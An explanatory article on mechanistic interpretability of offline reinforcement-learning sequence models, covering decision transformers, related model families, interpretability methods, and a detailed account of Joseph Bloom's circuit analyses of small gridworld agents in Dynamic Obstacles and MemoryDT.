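# Mechanistic interpretability of offline reinforcement-learning sequence models

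## What is an offline reinforcement-learning sequence model, and what does it mean to interpret one?

An offline reinforcement-learning sequence model is a neural network that learns to act by predicting the next action in recordings of earlier behaviour. The network is a transformer, the architecture behind large language models. It learns only from a fixed set of recordings of another program or a person, without acting in the environment during training. Researchers have trained such models on grid puzzles, Atari games, simulated walking robots and, more recently, robot arms that fold laundry.

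Mechanistic interpretability is the study of the computation inside a trained network. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) compares it to turning a compiled program back into human-readable source code. Interpreting a model that acts means explaining its choices, such as why it scored "turn right" above "go forward" at a given moment, and which of its parts caused the difference in scores.

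### Learning from recordings

Reinforcement learning describes an agent in an environment. At each step the agent receives an observation, takes an action and gets a reward, a single number. The agent's policy is the rule that turns observations into probabilities over actions. An episode is one run from start to finish. Its trajectory is the record of its observations, actions and rewards, and its return is the sum of those rewards. The aim is to find a policy with a high expected return.

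Normally the agent finds such a policy by trial and error. In offline reinforcement learning, it learns from a fixed set of recorded trajectories, often from a mediocre policy, and cannot try other actions to see what would have happened. The classical approach estimates a value for each action, meaning the reward likely to follow it, and picks the action with the highest estimate. A well-known weakness of this approach with fixed data is that actions that are rare in the records can get estimates that are far too high, and picking the highest estimate favors those errors.

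### The decision transformer

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Decision Transformer*, dropped the value estimate and treated the whole problem as sequence prediction. They label every step of a recorded trajectory with its return-to-go, the reward still to come. For a trajectory of n steps with rewards r₁ to rₙ, the label at step t is

R̂ₜ = rₜ + rₜ₊₁ + … + rₙ

Take a three-step trajectory from an imaginary gridworld. The agent steps right onto a coin (reward 1), steps up (reward 0), and steps up again through the exit (reward 2). The returns-to-go are R̂₁ = 1 + 0 + 2 = 3, R̂₂ = 0 + 2 = 2 and R̂₃ = 2. Within each step the order is return-to-go, observation, action, so the transformer receives nine tokens:

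3, o₁, right, 2, o₂, up, 2, o₃, up

A separate linear layer for each of the three types turns the raw input into a vector. For images, a convolutional network replaces the linear layer. The model then adds the same learned timestep vector to all three tokens of a step. It receives only the most recent K steps, or 3K tokens.

The prediction of each action comes from the position of the observation just before it. A causal mask stops every position from attending to later ones, so at o₂ the model has the label 2, the observation and everything earlier, while the answer "up" is still out of reach. For discrete actions the training loss is the average negative log-probability of the recorded actions:

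L = −(1/K) Σₜ log p(aₜ | R̂₁, o₁, a₁, …, R̂ₜ, oₜ)

If the model gives the three recorded actions probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, the loss is (0.69 + 0.22 + 0.11) / 3 = 0.34. For continuous actions, such as joint torques, the loss is the squared error. Chen and colleagues found no gain from also predicting the observations and returns-to-go.

This loss does not favour high returns. A second trajectory, in which the agent moved left and collected no reward, enters the training set as 0, o₁, left, and the model is trained to predict that "left" just as accurately. The model therefore learns which action tends to accompany a given observation in trajectories that went on to collect a given amount of reward.

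At run time there are no recorded future rewards to add up, so the user supplies the first request, here 3. The model reads 3 and o₁ and outputs an action. Suppose the agent steps right and collects the coin. The program around the model subtracts the reward of 1 from the request, appends the new request 2 and the new observation o₂, and runs the model again, repeating this until the episode ends. If the agent had missed the coin, the request would have stayed at 3 with only 2 still obtainable in the room. The program doesn't check whether a request is still achievable, and a request that never appeared with such a situation in the training data has no guaranteed effect.

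In Key-to-Door, one of Chen and colleagues' tests, the agent earns a reward for reaching a door only if it picked up a key two rooms earlier. After training on 10,000 trajectories of random actions, the decision transformer succeeded in 94.6% of episodes, compared with 1.6% for plain imitation of the same data. But imitating only the successful episodes reached 95.1%, so on this task the label has roughly the same effect as filtering the data. Filtering fares much worse when data are scarce. On the Atari game Pong, with 1% of the available recordings, imitating the best tenth of the steps scored 2.5 against the decision transformer's 106.1, on a scale where 100 is a professional player's score. This is probably because the decision transformer also learns from bad trajectories and uses their labels to distinguish them from good ones. That suggests looking for a mechanism by which a single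 number selects among several behaviours that share one set of weights.

Bhargava, Chitnis and colleagues (2023) compared decision transformers with value-based methods in *When Should We Prefer Decision Transformers for Offline Reinforcement Learning?* When they moved all the reward in each trajectory to its last step, on a standard benchmark of simulated walking and running, the average score of Conservative Q-Learning, a leading value-based method, fell from 83.6 to 40.8. The decision transformer's score fell only from 77.5 to 76.6. The decision transformers they used on this benchmark had about 730,000 parameters, far fewer than a typical language model.

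The history in the context also matters. When Chen and colleagues cut the Pong model's context from 50 steps to one, its score fell from 106.1 to 2.5. They suggest that the earlier steps may help the transformer work out which of the many policies in the data it is imitating. If so, part of the model's computation concerns which policy produced the recorded behaviour, in addition to the agent's current situation.

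### The rest of the family

Without the return-to-go token, a decision transformer does behaviour cloning, or pure imitation, which means it is trained to predict the recorded action from the observations and past actions. Pure imitation uses no reward, so by a strict definition it is not reinforcement learning. It belongs here because the trained model is the same kind of object, a transformer that reads a trajectory and outputs actions. Chen and colleagues' Atari baseline was a decision transformer without that token. The largest models in the family are also mostly imitators. *ExToken* (2026) describes a vision-language-action model as a policy that maps camera images and a written instruction to a chunk of upcoming actions, and lists expert demonstrations and reinforcement learning in the environment as the two sources of training.

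Some robot policies reintroduce a simpler label. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π\*0.6*, train a separate network to estimate how many steps remain until a task succeeds. From it they compute each action's advantage, meaning how much better things went after that action than the estimate had predicted. If the advantage exceeds a threshold for the task, the policy's input during training includes the text "Advantage: positive"; otherwise it includes "Advantage: negative". At run time the input always includes the positive version. This is similar to asking for a return, but with one bit in place of a number. The robot later collects its own attempts and the team retrains on the enlarged data set, so the method is not purely offline. The underlying language-and-vision model has about 4 billion parameters, several thousand times as many as Bhargava and colleagues' decision transformers.

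*Offline Reinforcement Learning as One Big Sequence Modeling Problem* (Janner, Li and Levine, 2021) introduced the Trajectory Transformer at about the same time as the decision transformer was proposed. The model predicts observations, rewards and reward-to-go as well as actions. Each dimension gets its own token, so a step with a 17-number observation and a 6-number action takes 25 tokens, including one for the reward and one for the reward-to-go. To choose an action, a program uses beam search, in which it repeatedly extends several candidate futures with the model's predictions and keeps those with the highest predicted reward. It then carries out the first action of the best candidate and starts again. Because ordinary code outside the network performs this search, the Trajectory Transformer's planning is not evidence that any transformer searches internally.

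Models in the last group are trained for in-context reinforcement learning, which means they get better at a new task from the experience in their context window while their weights stay fixed. *A Survey of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Moeini, Wang and colleagues, 2025) excludes the decision transformer from this category because it does not show such improvement. One of two common training methods is Algorithm Distillation. For *In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*, Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022) ran a conventional learning algorithm on many tasks and saved each complete history, from the poor early episodes to the competent later ones. They then trained a transformer to predict the next action across many episodes of such a history. It uses an imitation loss, with rewards in the context but no return label. Because the recorded learner keeps improving,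 the transformer can predict its actions well only by predicting the improvement too.

The Decision-Pretrained Transformer is trained on a different target. Lee, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, give the model interactions from one task plus a single query state, and train it to output the optimal action for that state. The interactions can be random or poor, but the optimal actions must come from someone who can already solve the training tasks, which is a strong requirement. On a new task, the set of interactions starts empty and grows as the model acts. How well either kind of model performs does not settle whether it carries out a learning algorithm internally. *From Weak Data to Strong Policy* (2026) reports that imitation-style targets still dominate this line of work. It proposes estimated action values as the target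 instead, arguing that imitating weak data teaches weak behaviour.

| Model | What it reads | What it learns to predict | Role of reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision transformer | returns-to-go, observations, actions | recorded action | label in training, request at run time |
| Behaviour cloning | observations, usually past actions | recorded action | none |
| Trajectory Transformer | observations, actions, rewards, reward-to-go | every token | guides an external search |
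| Algorithm Distillation | observations, actions and rewards across episodes | next action of a learner that is improving | evidence in the context |
| Decision-Pretrained Transformer | a set of interactions and a query state | optimal action | evidence in the context |

### The parts of the network

All of these models share the same internal layout, and the usual description of it comes from Elhage and colleagues. Each token position carries a vector called the residual stream. It starts as the token's embedding, and every layer reads from it and adds its output to it. The final vector is therefore the sum of the embedding and every layer's output.

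Each layer contains attention heads and an MLP. Attention heads move information between positions, and each head has two separable parts. The QK part (for query and key) determines how strongly the head attends to each available position by scoring the positions and converting the scores into weights that add up to one. The OV part (for output and value) determines what the head writes into the current position from the positions it attends to. The MLP is a small network that works on one position at a time and can combine information the heads have gathered, such as "wall ahead" and "high return requested".

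A decision transformer receives the requested return at the return-to-go position and predicts the action at the observation position. Only attention connects the two positions. Joseph points out in *Decision Transformer Interpretability* that if the requested return changes the action, at least one attention head must have moved information about it to the observation position.

The model computes a logit for each action by taking the dot product of its final vector with a learned vector for that action. A softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities. Adding the same constant to every logit doesn't change the probabilities, so a single logit means little by itself, and researchers work with the difference between two logits, such as the forward logit minus the right logit. The difference between the two actions' learned vectors is called the preference direction for that pair.

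The residual stream is a sum, so the logit difference is too. Suppose the observation embedding contributes +1.5 along the forward-minus-right direction, one head −0.4, a second head −2.0 and the MLP −0.7. The total is −1.6, which makes "right" about five times as probable as "forward", and the second head looks mainly responsible. Most transformers rescale the stream before reading it (layer normalisation), so the sum holds only once that scale is fixed. Joseph removed the rescaling to keep the arithmetic simple. The sum also counts only what each part writes directly, so if the second head caused the MLP to write −0.7, that indirect effect is not attributed to the head.

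A feature direction is a direction in activation or embedding space whose strength tracks some property of the input or task, such as the distance to a wall. A circuit is the set of components and connections between them that produces a given behaviour. For example, an attention head that detects an obstacle and an MLP that amplifies the head's output would form a small circuit.

### Reading a model and intervening on it

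Some methods examine a model's activations without changing them. For example, a probe is a small classifier or regressor trained to predict a property, such as the position of the exit, from the activations. If it succeeds, the activations contain that information, but the action logits may not depend on it.

A sparse autoencoder doesn't require the researcher to choose a property in advance. It learns a large dictionary of directions and rewrites each activation as a weighted sum of only a few of them. Researchers hope that many of these directions match something a person can name, and they check by looking at the inputs that activate each direction most strongly. This method alone is also descriptive, as are attention maps. Chen and colleagues trained a variant of their Key-to-Door model to predict returns, and found that its attention concentrated on the moments when the agent picked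 up the key or reached the door. This is suggestive, but it doesn't show whether the prediction would have changed without that attention.

Researchers get causal evidence by changing something inside the network and observing how the output changes. In ablation, they replace a component's output with zero or with its average over many inputs and see what behaviour disappears. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) repeats the objection that both replacements can push the network into states that never occur in normal operation, so some of the damage may be an artefact of the replacement.

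Activation patching avoids part of that problem by using values from a real run. Imagine two runs of a decision transformer with the exit straight ahead. The request is 2 in one run and 0 in the other, and the model walks into the exit in the first and turns away in the second. Copy one head's output from the first run into the second. If the model now walks into the exit, that output was sufficient to restore the behaviour. Copying in the other direction, from the second run into the first, tests whether the head was necessary. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) stresses that these are different questions, and they can get different answers. When either of two heads can do the job alone, corrupting one of them breaks nothing, although restoring one brings the behaviour back. To find a whole circuit, researchers typically start at the output, patch the connections leading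 into it, keep those that matter, and work backwards. (Usage varies: *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review, counts ablation as one form of patching.)

Steering is also a causal method, in which researchers add a direction to the model's activations, or set the direction's strength, while the model runs. It is a natural next step after training a probe or a sparse autoencoder, because it tests whether a direction used to read out a property can also change what the model does.

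### What changes when the model is not a language model

Most of these tools were developed on text, and some of their convenience depends on it. In a one-layer language model, Elhage and colleagues could describe a head's behaviour with tables indexed by words, showing which words attend to which and which next words become more likely as a result. A gridworld observation has no such vocabulary. In Joseph's setting, it is a 7 by 7 view with three numbers per square, and all 147 numbers are combined into one token, so the analyst has to interpret the weights in terms of squares and object codes. The output is easier to analyse because the model scores only three actions, while a language model scores tens of thousands of tokens.

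The return-to-go token has no good counterpart in text. Its embedding is a projection of one number, the requested return, so raising that number moves the embedding along a straight line (or a curve in the original design, which normalises its embeddings). A researcher can vary the number and hold everything else fixed, whereas rewording a sentence to ask for a slightly better answer changes several tokens at once, and usually their meaning too.

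Behaviour also unfolds over many forward passes, with the environment in between. A language model's output is fed back to it unchanged, but an agent's action changes the next observation and, through the reward, the next requested return. An edit inside the network therefore alters the network's later inputs. The edit's effect can be measured by the logit difference at one frozen observation or by the outcome of whole episodes, and the two measures can disagree. An ablation may halve the preference for an action yet leave it the favoured action at every step, while a much smaller shift at one junction can send the agent to the other side of the grid.

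## How does a one-layer decision transformer turn a requested return into an action?

The smallest worked example comes from Joseph Bloom, who analysed a decision transformer in 2023 as his final project at ARENA, a training programme for alignment researchers. His model plays a gridworld called Dynamic Obstacles. It has only two attention heads and one MLP, so he could switch each one off in turn and see which behaviour disappeared.

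### The room and the recordings

Farama Foundation's *Dynamic Obstacles*, the official page for the task, describes an empty room with a green goal square and moving obstacles. The agent can turn left, turn right or step forward. The obstacles move at random whatever the agent does, and in the version that Joseph used the goal always sits in the same corner. Walking into an obstacle ends the episode with a reward of −1, and by his account so does walking into a wall. Running out of time earns 0. Reaching the goal earns

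1 − 0.9 × (steps taken / steps allowed)

Success on the last allowed step therefore earns a reward of 0.1, and a reward of 0.90 means the agent arrived within a ninth of the allowed steps. All the reward comes at the end, so the return-to-go is the same at every step of a recording.

To get training data, Joseph trained an agent with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, and stored the trajectories it produced while learning. Sampling from several finished agents of different quality would have been cleaner, but this was quicker. The stored failures matter because they are the decision transformer's only examples of a return of −1.

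He tried models with zero, one and two layers, several widths, two or four heads, and contexts of one, three or nine timesteps. The one that performed well most reliably had a single layer, a residual stream of 128 numbers, two heads and a context of one timestep. Its input for each action is just two tokens, the requested return and the current observation. It has no memory of the previous step, which probably makes little difference in a room where the obstacles move at random.

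Joseph made the model more linear, and so easier to analyse, by removing layer normalisation and the tanh functions that Chen and colleagues applied to the input embeddings. Two non-linear steps remain, the softmax inside attention and the activation function inside the MLP. The tutorial *explaining the transformer circuits framework by example* shows how an MLP complicates the analysis. In a model without an MLP, a head's effect on the logits is a single matrix that can be computed from the weights. Adding an MLP creates an indirect path through the MLP, which the activation function splits in two, but doesn't change the matrix that determines where the head attends.

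### What the request changes

Before examining the model's internals, Joseph checked that it responds to the requested return. He ran 500 episodes for each of a range of initial requests and plotted the average return against the requested return. A perfectly calibrated model would produce a straight diagonal, but his produced an S-shaped curve. The agent reliably fails when the request is −1, mostly survives until time runs out when it is 0, and reliably reaches the goal when it is near 1. Departures from the diagonal between −1 and 0 mean little because no recorded trajectory had a return in that range.

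The gap between requested and achieved returns is harder to dismiss for requests between 0 and 1. By the reward formula, requesting 0.3 means asking the agent to arrive after 78% of the allowed steps. The agent tends to get closer to 0.8, which means arriving after about 22%. Joseph first attributed this to the random obstacles, which make it hard to arrive at a precise moment, and to the shortage of slow successes in the data. A commenter objected that random delays should average out, so an agent aiming for 14 steps could at least land between 10 and 18. Joseph granted that this might hold with unlimited data, but replied that slow successes are rare in his recordings and that misjudging the arrival time adds far less to the training loss than confusing success with failure. This seems a better explanation than the obstacles, since the model receives the step number through its timestep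 vector and so has the information it would need to delay its arrival.

In practice, the requested return selects one of three behaviours. Joseph tests the behaviour for the highest returns by requesting 0.90, because the reward formula makes a return of exactly 1 impossible.

| Does the agent avoid… | Request −1 | Request 0 | Request 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| walls? | yes | yes | yes |
| obstacles? | no | yes | yes |
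| the goal? | yes | yes | no |

Another commenter wondered whether the agent at −1 was just the successful agent with an added bias towards turning left. Joseph answered that the two behave in characteristically different ways. The table supports this, because a turning bias would not make an agent walk into obstacles that it otherwise avoids. Oddly, the agent at −1 still avoids walls, even though hitting one would satisfy the request just as well. Perhaps the PPO agent stopped hitting walls early in its training and left few examples to imitate.

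Joseph summarises the learned behaviour as a set of triples, each made up of a requested return, a fact about the observation, and the action they together select. For instance, when the requested return is −1 and the goal is ahead, the model turns. Some habits, such as the agent's tendency to circle the room clockwise, do not fit this scheme. Both heads and the MLP seem to contribute to this tendency. He guesses that the PPO agent happened to find success by going clockwise, and that this route then dominated the recordings.

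### Splitting the preference for going forward

For most of the analysis Joseph works with one preference direction, forward minus right. With w_F and w_R as the learned vectors for the two actions, the sum for this model is

forward logit − right logit = (e + h₀ + h₁ + m) · (w_F − w_R)

Here e is the embedding of the observation, including its timestep vector, h₀ and h₁ are the vectors the two heads add to the residual stream at the observation's position, and m is the vector the MLP adds there. The comparison leaves out the left action, which matters little here because the left and right logits are strongly correlated.

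He built an app that displays these contributions while a person plays the game from the keyboard. The player can ignore the model's highest-scoring action and walk the agent somewhere it would rarely go by itself, such as the square next to the goal when the requested return is −1. The player can also change only the requested return.

One might expect e to be neutral, since the model computes it before any information about the request has reached that position. It turns out to favour particular actions quite strongly. It pushes the agent forward when the way is clear or the goal is ahead, and pushes against going forward when a wall is ahead. When a commenter queried this, Joseph replied that some behaviours don't depend on the request, so the observation can encourage them directly. In effect e supplies a default action, and the heads and the MLP can overrule it. (The timestep vector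 also leans slightly further towards forward as an episode goes on. Joseph is unsure whether that means anything.)

### Two weights for four kinds of square

Three integers represent each square in the agent's view, one each for the object, its colour and its state. The state number records whether a door is open. This room has no doors, so the number is always 0, and training shrank its weights to nearly zero. The embedding multiplies each of the other two numbers by a learned vector. For the square directly ahead, Joseph found that the object number contributes +0.27 per unit along the forward/right direction and the colour number contributes −0.742 per unit.

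| Square ahead | Object number | Colour number | Contribution to forward over right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 1 | 0 | 0.27 × 1 = 0.27 |
| Wall | 2 | 5 | 0.27 × 2 − 0.742 × 5 = −3.17 |
| Obstacle | 6 | 2 | 0.27 × 6 − 0.742 × 2 = 0.136 |
| Goal | 8 | 1 | 0.27 × 8 − 0.742 × 1 = 1.42 |

Compared with leaving the square empty, putting a wall there lowers the preference for forward by 3.44, which cuts the odds of forward against right by a factor of about 31. An obstacle lowers it by only 0.13, which cuts the odds by about an eighth. The goal raises it by 1.15, which roughly triples the odds. This part of the model therefore responds strongly to walls, weakly to the goal, and hardly at all to obstacles.

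Joseph blames the encoding, and criticises his own choice of it. The integers are arbitrary labels, but a linear layer treats them as quantities, so it treats an obstacle (6) as three quarters of a goal (8). Any negative weight on the object number that deters the agent from obstacles deters it from the goal even more. Early versions of the model avoided both. Joseph fixed this by training more often on the last step of each trajectory, when successful agents enter the goal. In the final model, the object weight is positive, and a negative colour weight deters the agent instead. Grey walls have the highest colour number in the room, so they take most of the penalty, while for blue obstacles the effects of the two weights almost cancel.

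This can't be the whole explanation, because the encoding allows an obstacle detector. With the same object weight and a colour weight of −1.2, an obstacle would lower the preference by about 1.05 relative to an empty square, and the goal would still raise it by 0.69. Another reason may be that the embedding can only apply a fixed penalty, whatever return is requested. That works for walls, which should always be avoided, but would sometimes be wrong for obstacles, which should be avoided when the requested return is 0 or 0.90 but not when it is −1. A component that receives the requested return is therefore better suited to penalising obstacles. Joseph later reran the experiment with what he calls a "less nasty encoding" and got mostly similar results that were a little easier to interpret, which is consistent with the integer encoding having distorted the solution without determining it.

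The usual remedy is one-hot encoding, which gives every possible object, colour and state its own yes-or-no input and hence its own weights. Farama Foundation's *Source code for minigrid.wrappers* includes code for this conversion.

The table also covers only one of the 49 squares. Other squares have weights large enough to matter, and the embedding seems to draw on many of them. Joseph connects this with the diversity hypothesis from *Understanding RL Vision*, an earlier study of a game-playing network that processes images. The hypothesis is that interpretable features tend to arise if, and only if, the training data are diverse enough at the relevant level of abstraction. Joseph's room varies little. Walls always stand next to other walls, and the goal never changes corner or colour. A network can recognise the goal by its object number, its colour or the walls around it, and nothing in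 training favours the interpretation a person would find natural. He proposed moving the goal and varying the colours to force cleaner abstractions. That would test the hypothesis, which a single model trained in a single room can only illustrate.

### Removing one part at a time

The attributions show which parts push which way. To find out whether the behaviour depends on them, Joseph ablated the parts one at a time. These are his three main cases, with averages as the replacement (zeros gave similar results):

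| Part removed | Situation | Request | Probability of forward, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head 0 | facing the goal, coming from above | −1 | about 0 → 0.48 |
| Head 1 | facing an obstacle | 0.90 | about 0 → 0.90 |
| MLP | facing the goal, coming from the left | −1 | about 0 → 0.88 |

Without head 0, the agent may step into a goal it should avoid, and without head 1, it walks into obstacles that would ruin a good run. Removing head 0 has the weaker effect. Forward is then the most likely action, with a probability of 0.48, but the agent is still slightly more likely to turn left or right than to go forward.

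Both heads only discourage the agent from moving forward. Head 0 holds it back from the goal when the requested return is −1 or 0, but doesn't draw it toward the goal when the request is positive. Head 1 holds it back from obstacles, but doesn't push it into them when the request is −1. The push forward comes mostly from the observation embedding. Removing either head also weakens the MLP's contribution against moving forward, so part of each head's effect passes through the MLP, which amplifies it. The requested return at which head 1 starts to hold the agent back is less certain, because Joseph says in discussing the ablation that the model avoids obstacles at requests above roughly 0.2 to 0.3, but his table of behaviours shows it avoiding them at 0 too.

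The agent uses one component to avoid the goal when it approaches from above and another when it approaches from the left, probably because its view rotates with it. The agent always faces the top of its own 7 by 7 view, so it has a wall on its left when it approaches the corner from above and on its right when it approaches from the left. The network therefore receives different inputs in the two cases and seems to have learned a separate response to each, so neither head 0 nor the MLP is a general detector of goals.

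### The obstacle-avoidance circuit

Joseph traced one behaviour through the weights themselves. Suppose the request is 0.90 and an obstacle stands directly ahead. At the observation's position, head 1 can attend to two things, the request token and the observation itself. If it gives the request a share a of its attention, the observation gets 1 − a, and the head writes

h₁ = a × (OV output for the request) + (1 − a) × (OV output for the observation)

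The QK weights determine a. For the square ahead, the score for attending to the request falls by 0.244 per unit of object number and 0.217 per unit of colour number. An empty square thus contributes −0.24 to that score, a wall −1.57, an obstacle −1.90 and the goal −2.17. These values are for a request of 1, and only their relative sizes matter here because attention normally divides such scores by a constant. A wall, obstacle or goal in front of the agent therefore moves head 1's attention away from the request and onto the observation.

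The OV weights determine what the head then writes. For the square ahead, they change the forward logit by −0.864 per unit of object number and +0.168 per unit of colour number. If head 1 attended only to the observation, an empty square would lower the forward logit by 0.86 and an obstacle would lower it by 4.85. The MLP amplifies this difference. When an obstacle is ahead, the head and MLP together outweigh the observation embedding's positive contribution to the forward logit, so the agent turns.

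Joseph also argues that going forward loses some support when head 1 attends less to the request, because the request's embedding has a dot product of about 1.13 with the forward/right direction. This step is less certain than the others because that dot product is measured before the head's OV weights transform the embedding. The request token affects the action logits only through those weights, which can shrink or reverse the vector, so the effect depends on the dot product after the transformation.

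The same arithmetic suggests why the model stops avoiding obstacles when the requested return is −1. The request's embedding scales with the requested return, so a negative request reverses its sign. An obstacle ahead then raises the attention score for the request, so head 1 attends less to the observation and the −4.85 has less effect. This explanation ignores the timestep vector, which doesn't change sign. It also doesn't apply to a request of 0, where the product is zero but the model still avoids obstacles.

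The goal is a more serious problem for this explanation. Its object number is 8, so by the same weights head 1 would lower the forward logit by 6.74 when the goal is ahead, more than it does for an obstacle. Joseph notes that the OV weights penalise both. Yet at a requested return of 0.90, the agent avoids the obstacle and enters the goal. The observation embedding favours the goal over the obstacle by only 1.28, less than the extra 1.90 that head 1 subtracts for the goal. Something else must distinguish the two, perhaps the MLP or the weights on other squares, since the goal always has walls around it and an obstacle in open floor does not. The circuit explains how the model stops for an object in its path, but how it makes an exception for the goal is still unknown.

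### How much weight the study can bear

Joseph calls the work a "proof of concept (and practice!)" and doesn't count any of it as rigorous evidence. He found his cases by playing the game and looking at linear attributions, so he could easily have missed situations that contradict his account. He did no activation patching. His documentation for the project lists causal scrubbing as future work. In this stricter test, the researcher swaps activations that a proposed explanation treats as interchangeable and checks whether the behaviour stays the same.

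Joseph also chose the training settings to make the model as interpretable as possible. He kept training long after the loss had stopped falling meaningfully, so that weight decay, which pulls all weights towards zero, would favour a general solution over a memorised one. An example command in the documentation runs for 5,000 passes with a weight decay of 0.001. He saw some evidence that the model performed well long before it was interpretable, and he suspects that many models perform well without ever learning tidy abstractions. If he is right, another model with the same score in the same room might not have a head like head 1.

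The ablations separated the trained behaviours so cleanly that they surprised both Joseph and a commenter who had already expected such behaviours to switch on and off with context, though Joseph added that reasons were easy to think of afterwards. He saw no strong reason to expect the same in larger models, and said he would look for a precise measure of the effect if it reappeared in a bigger model with a harder task and a longer context. The architecture explains some of the separation. Only two heads can carry the requested return to the action, so any behaviour that depends on the request has to involve at least one of them. But the architecture didn't guarantee that one head would handle the goal and the other the obstacles.

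He had picked the simplest task he could because he hoped to move on to models whose goals a researcher could edit. By May 2023 he had dropped most of the simplifications. His follow-up, *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of a GridWorld Agent-Simulator (Part 1 of N)*, introduces MemoryDT, a three-layer model with one-hot observations and layer normalisation restored. MemoryDT's calibration was much like that of the Dynamic Obstacles model. Both distinguish success from failure, but neither has learned how the size of the requested return relates to the time taken. The integer encoding and missing normalisation therefore probably did not cause this problem in the smaller model.

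## How does a decision transformer with a memory carry an instruction to the moment of choice?

The Dynamic Obstacles model chose every action from a single view of the room. Joseph's next model, MemoryDT, plays a game that requires memory. The agent sees an object at the start, walks down a corridor and has to turn toward the matching object at the end. Some part of the network therefore has to move information about the first object from an early position in the sequence to a later one.

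### One glimpse of a key or a ball

Farama Foundation's *Memory*, the official page for the task, describes a small starting room and a narrow hallway that ends in a split, with an object at each end. In Joseph's version, the starting room contains the "instruction", which is either a key or a ball, and the split has two "targets", always one key and one ball. Reaching either target ends the episode. The target that matches the instruction earns the same time-discounted reward as in Dynamic Obstacles. Reaching the wrong target or running out of time earns 0.

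Only the identity of the instruction and the arrangement of the targets vary, which gives four possible rooms:

| Instruction | Target on the left | Target on the right | Correct turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| key | key | ball | left |
| key | ball | key | right |
| ball | key | ball | right |
| ball | ball | key | left |

This is an exclusive-or rule, so changing either fact reverses the correct turn, and neither fact alone favours a side. The best route takes six actions: four steps forward, a turn and one more step. Joseph's later study with Jay Bailey, *Features and Adversaries in MemoryDT* (2023), gives the return for this route as 0.892, which implies a limit of 50 steps (1 − 0.9 × 6/50 = 0.892). The targets are visible from the starting square and at the split, but on the best route the agent sees the instruction only in its first frame.

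Cherepanov, Staroverov and colleagues (2023) point out in *Recurrent Action Transformer with Memory* that in tasks like this, the model's context has to include both the past event and the decision that depends on it. MemoryDT's context covers nine timesteps. The first frame is still in the context when the agent reaches the split after four actions, and it drops out after nine. An agent that wandered longer would have to go back and look at the instruction again.

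### A careful player and a noisy one

For training data, Joseph took a recurrent network from an earlier project called BabyAI, trained it with PPO until it reliably solved the task, and recorded 24,000 episodes of its play. In a third of them he sampled actions at temperature 1, which uses the network's own probabilities. In the rest he used temperature 5, which divides every logit by five before the softmax. If the logit for "forward" is 5 higher than the logit for "left", forward is about 148 times as likely as left at temperature 1, but only 2.7 times as likely at temperature 5. At the higher temperature the network strays from the route and sometimes recovers, so the recordings contain both mistakes and corrections.

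The recordings also contain pointless actions. The game accepts seven actions, but only the two turns and the step forward are useful here. PPO training gave the recurrent network a small bonus for varied choices, and the network learned to earn it with useless actions that barely reduced its reward. Sampling at temperature 5 then added many more of these actions to the recordings.

MemoryDT has three layers with eight attention heads each, and over a million parameters. It reads 26 tokens, which is three for each of nine timesteps, minus the final action that it has to predict. One-hot encoding turns each observation into 980 binary inputs, one for each of 20 possible properties in each square of a 7 × 7 grid. A key two squares ahead and a key three squares ahead are therefore separate inputs, and the model has to learn any relation between them during training.

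*A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of a GridWorld Agent-Simulator (Part 1 of N)* is inconsistent about the model's width. It gives the residual stream 256 dimensions but the return-to-go embedding 128. The width is almost certainly 256, because the model has eight heads of 32 dimensions each and Bloom and Bailey also report observation vectors of length 256. The 128 may be left over from the Dynamic Obstacles model, which had that width.

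### A routine with one decision in it

Before examining MemoryDT's internals, Joseph played the game at length through his app and watched the model's action probabilities, a practice he calls "model psychology". With a request of 0.90, MemoryDT consistently walks to the end of the corridor, turns toward the matching object and steps forward, with very high confidence at each step as long as nobody disturbs it. With a request of 0, it turns the other way and walks to the wrong object.

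The only real decision in the routine is which way to turn at the split. If a person makes that turn for the model, it then goes forward even if it had favored the other direction, with one exception described below. So a high request usually doesn't make it undo a wrong turn. A model that compared the object in front of it with the instruction at every step would presumably turn back.

The exception, which Joseph calls the "look back", occurs in one of the four rooms, where the instruction is a key, the key is on the left and the ball is on the right. With a requested return near 0.90, the model does not strongly favor any one action at the split. If the agent always takes the highest-scoring action, it turns right twice, which brings the instruction back into view. It then turns right a third time, which leaves it facing the same way as a single left turn would, and collects the reward.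 The detour takes two extra actions and lowers the return from 0.892 to 0.856, a small difference for a model that has not learned how the requested return relates to time.

With a request of 0 in the same room, the model turns right, toward the wrong object, 88% of the time. The information that separates the winning turn from the losing one must therefore reach the decision in some form, at least when the request is 0. Yet the model's hesitation in this room could suggest that it has lost the instruction. Joseph did not explain this contradiction. Bloom and Bailey later found that the model follows the exclusive-or rule only imperfectly at high requests, which is consistent with the hesitation but doesn't explain it.

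A request of 0 also spreads the model's probabilities much more evenly across actions, especially once the agent has left the routine. The model gives some probability to useless actions such as "done" and "drop", which it never does at 0.90. This is probably because a return of 0 is evidence about which player produced the episode. Suppose the careful player failed in 1% of its 8,000 episodes and the noisy one in 60% of its 16,000. Then 9,600 of the 9,680 failures would come from the noisy player, so imitating a failed episode would mostly mean imitating that player's scattered choices. Joseph notes that the evidence is imperfect, since the noisy player sometimes succeeds. Even when the request stays the same, the model seems to start behaving like the noisy player if the agent is pushed off the best route.

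### Where one head attends

The software fills the context from the right, so when the agent stands at the split, its five frames occupy timesteps 5 to 9 and blank padding fills the first four. S5 is the frame that shows the instruction, and S9 is the view at the split, from which the model predicts the turn. R5 to R9 are the matching return-to-go tokens.

Joseph shows the attention map of one head in the first layer at two requests, 0.90 and 0. At 0.90, the observation and action tokens attend to S5, but the return-to-go tokens don't. The action tokens also seem to attend to earlier actions, which he suspects could be a form of memorisation or a way of working out which player the model is imitating. At 0, the observation tokens still attend to S5, but the action and return-to-go tokens after R7 now attend to it.

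He attributes this division by token type to the three types' separate embeddings. The switch to R7 is curious because every return-to-go token in the sequence contains the same number. In the first layer, R7 differs from the other return-to-go tokens only in its timestep vector, so the head must be selecting it by its position.

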